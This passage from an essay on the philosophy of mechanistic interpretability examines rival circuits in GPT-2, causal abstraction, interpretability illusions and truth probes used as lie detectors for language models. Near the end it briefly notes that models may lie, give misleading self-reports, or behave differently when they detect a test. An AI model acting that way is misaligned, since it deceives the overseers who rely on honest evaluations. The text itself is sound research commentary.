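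Some of this variation is harmless. Zero ablation destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes under zero ablation must include the parts that produce it. Mean ablation preserves that information and tests only how the model chooses between names. A new mechanist would expect these different phenomena to have different mechanisms. Miller and colleagues confirmed the point on tiny models compiled from known programs. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" using the same kind of ablation as the search.

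This defence doesn't cover every change in the score. The score also rose when Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged the percentages, instead of averaging first, but the order of these steps doesn't affect what the model does.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits directly, using a search that penalised any overlap with a circuit it had already found. In GPT-2, the search produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. They shared only 96 connections, yet each favoured the right name in every test sentence when all other connections were set to zero. The researchers also found a circuit of three connections, and found good alternatives when they excluded any one of the three.

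Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model's normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that more than one circuit can pass the tests. Running a circuit alone, with everything else set to zero, is far from normal operation. And when they removed either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though more than nine tenths of the other circuit remained. An independent second mechanism should have kept working.

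*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports non-unique circuits in models other than GPT-2, namely Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It compares this to what biologists call degeneracy, in which different structures perform the same function. If the circuits do perform the same function, their non-uniqueness would be a fairly minor problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, finds that circuits obtained through different defensible analysis choices are not functionally interchangeable.

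### Causal relevance and content

Many demonstrations are simpler than tracing a full circuit, because researchers just alter a group of neurons and see the answer change. In an example from Cammarata's essay on neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" if researchers remove 18 particular neurons. Removing 18 random neurons makes little difference.

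Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much such a result establishes. Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models rather than testing those 18. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could measure the effect of every one.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the answer margin, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong options, by 27%. Setting random neurons to zero had no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the same group cut the margin by 24% on new questions. These results could easily have led someone to claim that they had found the model's capital-city neurons.

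But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about Paris or any other city. The neurons supply a steady signal that later parts of the network depend on. They are causally relevant in the interventionist's sense, but they don't explain why the model answers "Paris" and not "Stockholm". Siegel and Craver had this kind of case in mind when they warned that true counterfactuals can fail to explain anything.

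For the second study, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons while the model answered the first step ("Who is the main character?") and patched them in while it answered the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here, "Simba") to the correct one in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B, while patching random neurons never had this effect.

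These neurons seem to carry content. Patching them raised the score of "Simba" and lowered that of "Scar", and the same neurons had little effect on other two-step questions. But patching in activations from an unrelated question also typically cut the margin by 85 to 92%, so part of the effect is just disruption.

Changing the model's answer rarely required all 12 neurons. Between one and eight were enough, depending on the question. For some of the questions where the whole group changed the preferred answer, Yavuz found two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Yavuz judged this from the scores and did not check these separate subsets by having the models generate text.

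In those cases, the neurons' effects roughly add up, and the answer changes once the total passes a threshold, so finding two separate subsets that each change the answer doesn't show that the model contains two mechanisms. If eight people lean on a heavy door that four could open, two separate groups of four could each open it, but all eight are doing the same thing. The data fit this reading, since separate subsets turned up in 13 of 15 cases where the model's original margin was small and in only 4 of 13 where it was large, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The study does refute any claim that one particular group of neurons is necessary for the change.

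### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the field's tests provide what statisticians call identifiability, which here means that only one explanation passes. They listed all the possible explanations for networks with only a few neurons and counted how many passed, which nobody can do for a large model.

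Their main example is a small neural network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried the two strategies that interpretability researchers use.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output fits the neuron's activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations.

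The second strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched for ways to map each one's steps onto groups of neurons so that intervening on the algorithm and on the network had matching effects. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. Together the two strategies yielded more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

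As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the sparsest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

There are good reasons to doubt that these numbers apply to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The circuit test did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only in parts they don't need. When the researchers trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. A language model does a vast number of things at once, which may constrain its explanations much more.

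However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but think anyone who believes it does should show why. That seems fair, given the rival circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia.

### A stricter standard

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reply that many of these tests are too weak. The definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires an explanation to be falsifiable and ontic. The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, meaning it traces a continuous chain from cause to effect, and model-level, meaning it concerns the network and not the surrounding software, such as search tools.

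The target of such an explanation is what they call the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned in training. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches this account step by step, meaning that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's actual activations over some range of inputs.

This standard would probably eliminate many of the 85 XOR circuits. Removing some of a neuron's inputs often changes its activations, so a circuit can give the right outputs even though its internal steps no longer match those of the full network.

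Explanatory faithfulness is less help in choosing between rival interpretations of the same circuit. These interpretations agree on the neurons and their activations but differ over which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Comparing an algorithm's steps with a network's activations requires a translation between them, and explanatory faithfulness does not determine which translation to use. It also gives a perfect score to a complete record of the network's arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that such a record is a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating, so they need further criteria to choose a good explanation.

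They argue that the ur-explanation is unique by adapting the "no miracles" defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They apply it first to networks, arguing that networks predict new cases so well that their internal states must correspond to real structure in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations, arguing that if an explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave as representations under intervention, it probably matches the ur-explanation.

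Neither step supports the conclusion that the explanation is unique. Success is some evidence that an explanation is roughly true, but it cannot single out one explanation when many incompatible ones succeed equally well, as they do for XOR. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that the original argument concerns new predictions, and that XOR leaves almost nothing new to predict. That is a reason to expect fewer rival explanations in a capable model, but not to expect exactly one. Their standard therefore rules out some rivals but only assumes that no others remain.

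Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. "Alien concepts", which a model relies on but no human could grasp, would threaten the principle. They present it as a conjecture that interpretability research needs, and leave arguments for it to future work. Even if the principle is true, it would not show that an explanation is unique, because people may be able to understand several incompatible ones.

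A pragmatist would question whether an explanation must be unique. Méloux and colleagues set out this view, which draws on philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen and holds that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what they care about. Physicists, for example, accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

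The pragmatist is right to tolerate rival circuits that correctly predict the results of every intervention of interest, but circuits often differ in their predictions. If the regular name movers alone copied the name, ablating them should have stopped the copying, and it barely did. A mistake like that would matter a great deal to someone trying to remove a dangerous ability from a model, so a pragmatist still has reason to reject incomplete circuits.

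### From information to organisation

Much of this disagreement comes from treating different kinds of evidence as if they supported the same claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the history of neuroscience to distinguish the inferences involved. It starts from the principle that every result depends on how researchers measure it, which the shifting faithfulness scores illustrate.

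They also want researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a good reason to do so. In five language models, circuits built from large components were consistent across examples of a task but overlapped heavily between tasks, while circuits built from neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example.

A probe alone cannot show that a network uses the information it encodes, since the network may encode a grammatical property that its task does not require. The network does use Yavuz's capital-city neurons, but they show no sign of carrying information about the particular question. The evidence for both information and use is stronger for the neurons in the two-step questions.

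Showing that a model uses a part doesn't show what causal role the part plays. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts song, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover, so the sudden disruption is weak evidence of what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part supposedly performs and testing predictions specific to that operation. The copying test did this for the name movers. There is less evidence for the duplicate token heads, because Wang and colleagues ran out of time for some of the checks they thought necessary.

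Researchers need to know how these roles depend on one another to establish how the parts are organised. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one side of a mouse's premotor cortex, the activity preparing a movement soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time for the movement. Together, the experiments showed that the two sides were partly redundant and that each could restore the other's activity. Path patching provides this kind of evidence for the main route through the name-completion circuit, but the large gaps in the completeness test mean that important dependencies remain unexplained.

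Hu and colleagues ask what stays the same when conditions change, and cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm remains fairly consistent across training and model size, even when different components implement it. If that holds for name completion, the three-step rule may be a better explanation than the list of 26 heads, and rival circuits would matter mainly where they implement different rules.

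## Reading algorithms and beliefs off a network's internal states

To say that GPT-2 completes names by a three-step rule is to make a claim about an algorithm, whichever heads carry it out. Matching outputs cannot establish the claim, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose comparing interventions instead. A researcher changes something inside the network, runs it, and translates the resulting state into the terms of the algorithm. She then makes the matching change to the algorithm and runs that. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two results agree for every intervention i in a specified set:

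τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i)

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other.

### One intervention, worked through

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches, sets B₂ to 1 if the second pair matches, and answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

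Their hand-built network receives the four objects as numbers, here 0 or 1. Its first four hidden units compute differences and replace negative values with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

So p = h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference within the first pair, and q = h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference within the second. The remaining units compute

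y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

and the network answers yes when y is zero. If both pairs match, every term is zero. If only one matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no. If neither matches, the total is −1.98, so y is zero and the answer is yes. The minus signs are essential, since adding the last two terms would give 1.98 and the wrong answer.

The translation sets B₁ to 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, and B₂ to 1 when h₃ and h₄ are equal. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), in which only the second pair matches, the hidden units are (1, 0, 0, 0), y is 0.01, and the answer is no. We then patch in the values that h₃ and h₄ have on the input (0, 0, 0, 1), where the second pair differs. The hidden units become (1, 0, 0, 1), p and q are both 1, y falls to zero, and the answer changes to yes. In the algorithm, the corresponding intervention changes B₂ from 1 to 0. B₁ is already 0, so the two are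 equal and the answer is again yes. The network and the algorithm also give the same answer under every other patch of this kind, so the network implements the algorithm.

Researchers who trained a network on a version of this puzzle could not find sets of neurons that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They did find matching variables after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each new coordinate mixed many neurons. The rotation is an alignment map, a function that translates the network's states into those of the algorithm. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting it until patches have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Researchers score the result by its interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

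### When any algorithm will fit

Nothing in the definition requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible function may serve, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof needs four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
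- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, if the hidden state identifies the input, the map can look up what the algorithm would do with that input and select a state that leads to the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

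Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used the name-completion task and an algorithm whose one inner variable records the order of the names. On randomly initialised Pythia language models, their non-linear maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. However, for one equality-puzzle algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. They attributed this to the limited capacity of their maps.

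The results on random models go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random model does not implement the algorithm even on the permissive definition, because without intervention the algorithm gives the right name and the model does not. So a high score on patches can be worthless by itself, and researchers should at least check that the network can do the task.

That check does not remove the theorem's threat to networks that can. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result and keep the permissive definition. They think a minimal interventionist can ask only for control of the network in the algorithm's terms, which any map provides, however contorted. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. They describe a circuit for the equality puzzle in which one part records whether the first pair matches and another computes the final answer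 directly from all four objects. No single part records whether the second pair matches, although this follows from the first pair's result and the final answer. Under a suitable translation, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm, but setting B₁ then means rewriting the second part's rule as well as changing a value.

On their view, a good explanation also helps researchers, who see only a small sample of a system's behavior, predict what it will do with other inputs or after more training. If a child solves the puzzle for shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm, she should also be able to solve it for arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she can tell up from down but can't solve it, she was using a narrower method. They cite evidence that this works for language models, where variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a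 task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

Requiring maps to generalise is a good answer to the ones Sutter and colleagues built, because their accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training data. But the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the requirement is empty until someone says how far an explanation must generalise. Geiger, Harding and Icard also want the map to use states "native to how the system works", but they offer no independent way to identify those states. They expect the right restrictions to differ between systems and tasks.

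The usual remedy is to restrict maps to linear functions, and some evidence supports it. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's score followed the model's own ability much more closely than the non-linear map's did. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Causal abstraction therefore remains usable despite the theorem, but the evidence for a claimed algorithm has to come largely from its predictions on data that wasn't used to fit the map.

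### Patches that open an unused route

Even a single direction, the simplest linear case, can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe what they call an interpretability illusion, and a toy network shows how it arises. The network has three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The input reaches the output only through h₃. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the state for x = 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two states differ by 4 in h₁ and are the same in h₂. The patch splits this difference equally between the two units, adding 2 to each, so the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores x.

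She has not, because the first unit varies with the input but cannot affect the output, while the second could affect the output but never varies. The patch uses information from the first unit to activate the second and leaves h₃ unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2's name-completion task. Distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names, but it was in a layer of ordinary neurons that contributed very little to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. They argue that such directions should be common in layers between two components that pass information to each other. The effect may also explain why researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing weights where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method altogether, since they also found a direction for the names' position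 that passed further checks on its role in the circuit.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which several of them had helped to develop. Their main objection is that the test for an illusion can flag a genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues remove from a direction the part that cannot affect the output, and suspect an illusion if patching along the rest has a much smaller effect. In the toy network, the genuine route, h₃, fails this test. Changes to h₂ and h₃ can cancel out, so part of the h₃ direction counts as having no effect, and patching along the rest gives 1.8 instead of 5.

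Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patches in the suspect layers produced the required answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues used a different measure, the average change in the gap between the two names' scores. If stronger examples turned up, Wu and colleagues would treat them as discoveries about the network's latent causal structure rather than as illusions.

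They are right about the test, and the low success rate is a serious weakness in the GPT-2 result. But the unused route is not part of the mechanism, even if it is called a discovery. In the toy network, no input ever sets h₂ to 2, so h₂ plays no part in how the network ordinarily copies x. The route therefore fails Craver and colleagues' matching condition, which requires the experimenter to produce the same activity that occurs in normal operation. A patch that works by activating the route is evidence of what the network could do.

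### What makes an internal state a representation

Reading h₃ and h₄ as "the second pair matches" attributes a meaning to them, in addition to causes and effects. Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023 for when an internal state represents a property, and Geiger, Harding and Icard apply them to the equality puzzle. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. The two units satisfy the first criterion because they are equal exactly when the second pair matches. They satisfy the second because patching them changed the answer. As for the third, a researcher can set the units to their state for a matching pair when the second pair doesn't match, and the network will then answer wrongly.

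Misrepresentation is harder to establish when nobody intervenes. Suppose a trained network follows the three-step algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. The network seems to misrepresent that pair, but only by the standard of the three-step algorithm. A second algorithm, with the exception written into it, fits the network perfectly and counts the answer as correct. To call the answer an error, a researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its slightly worse fit. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest she might do so because simpler algorithms tend to predict better, or because the larger system treats the answer as a mistake and tends to correct it.

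In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher of cognitive science separates the question of what a model represents (the content) from the question of which part of the model represents it (the vehicle). The main danger in trying to read a model's beliefs is finding a vehicle but being wrong about its content.

### Probes for belief

If a language model has something like beliefs, reading them from its activations might reveal when it asserts something it does not believe. Levinstein and Herrmann note in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* that asking the model is not enough, because it may hallucinate or lie. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier, or probe, on the activations a model produced as it processed sentences labelled true or false. They found that the probe could classify new sentences, and described this as extracting the model's internal belief. Burns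 and colleagues had already reported a method that needed no labels.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on affirmative sentences, did not generalize to negated ones. Adding "not" to a true sentence makes it false, so a probe that had found a representation of truth should have classified the negated sentence as false. The probes had often picked up something that only correlated with truth in the training sentences. In Harding's terms, the activations carried information that helped to classify those sentences, but not information about truth in general.

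In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set out what a better result would need to show. They propose four standards:

- **Accuracy:** the representation should generally be correct where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the model's representations should fit together logically, so that it does not treat both a sentence and its negation as true.
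- **Uniformity:** the same kind of representation should work across different subjects.
- **Use:** the representation should help to produce the model's output.

The more fully a representation meets these standards, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

Later probes have done considerably better. Marks and Tegmark found that in large enough models a single direction separated true from false statements across several datasets, and that changing activations along that direction made the models treat false statements as true. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. This would explain the earlier failure, because a probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish the two directions.

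Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) ran the most direct test in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, measuring probes against all four standards. Accuracy was strong in large models. Steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as evidence of use. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was moderate. Results were especially good for probes on single attention heads.

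These findings answer much of the original criticism, but the evidence that the model uses these directions is weaker than it looks. Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but as the toy network illustrates, this doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when nobody interferes. A stronger test would remove the information from ordinary runs and check whether the model loses its ability to tell true statements from false ones. The states' moderate coherence is also a limitation, because a state that often conflicts with its own logical consequences is a poor candidate for belief.

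### Whether belief has to be read from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes could settle the matter even if they met all four standards. Their main argument uses Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan everything she says in court around that, without believing it. What she accepts guides her behaviour, is coherent and covers many subjects, so it could meet much the same standards as a belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is practically at stake. To tell them apart, someone has to observe the lawyer outside court, or change the stakes and see how she behaves.

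Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse for this. They add that a probe for truth may instead have found a related property, such as being reasonable or being widely believed by experts, because these properties apply to mostly the same sentences. They would start from behaviour observed across many kinds of conversation and give internal methods a smaller role. In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the subject. Friedman and Duede point out that someone can report and act on this result without deciding whether the models believe anything.

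Friedman and Duede are right that a probe tested in one kind of context cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, but behaviour alone cannot distinguish them either. A model that changes its answer after a debate may have changed its mind or may be going along with the other speaker, and its choice of utensils could change in either case. Friedman and Duede also accept that models' reports about their own workings are often misleading, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it.

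The best reply is to combine behavioural and mechanistic research. Williams and colleagues argue that the contrast between them is misleading, since behaviour suggests which mechanisms to look for and shows what the parts contribute. To separate belief from acceptance, researchers could hold the evidence fixed, vary what is at stake, and use a probe to record the supposed truth representation along with the model's answer. If the answer changes but the representation does not, the model is probably saying something other than what it represents as true. If the representation also changes with the stakes, it looks more like acceptance. Friedman and Duede reasonably say that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself. Their argument counts against attributing beliefs based on existing probes, but it gives no reason to think that better experiments on internal states must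 fail.
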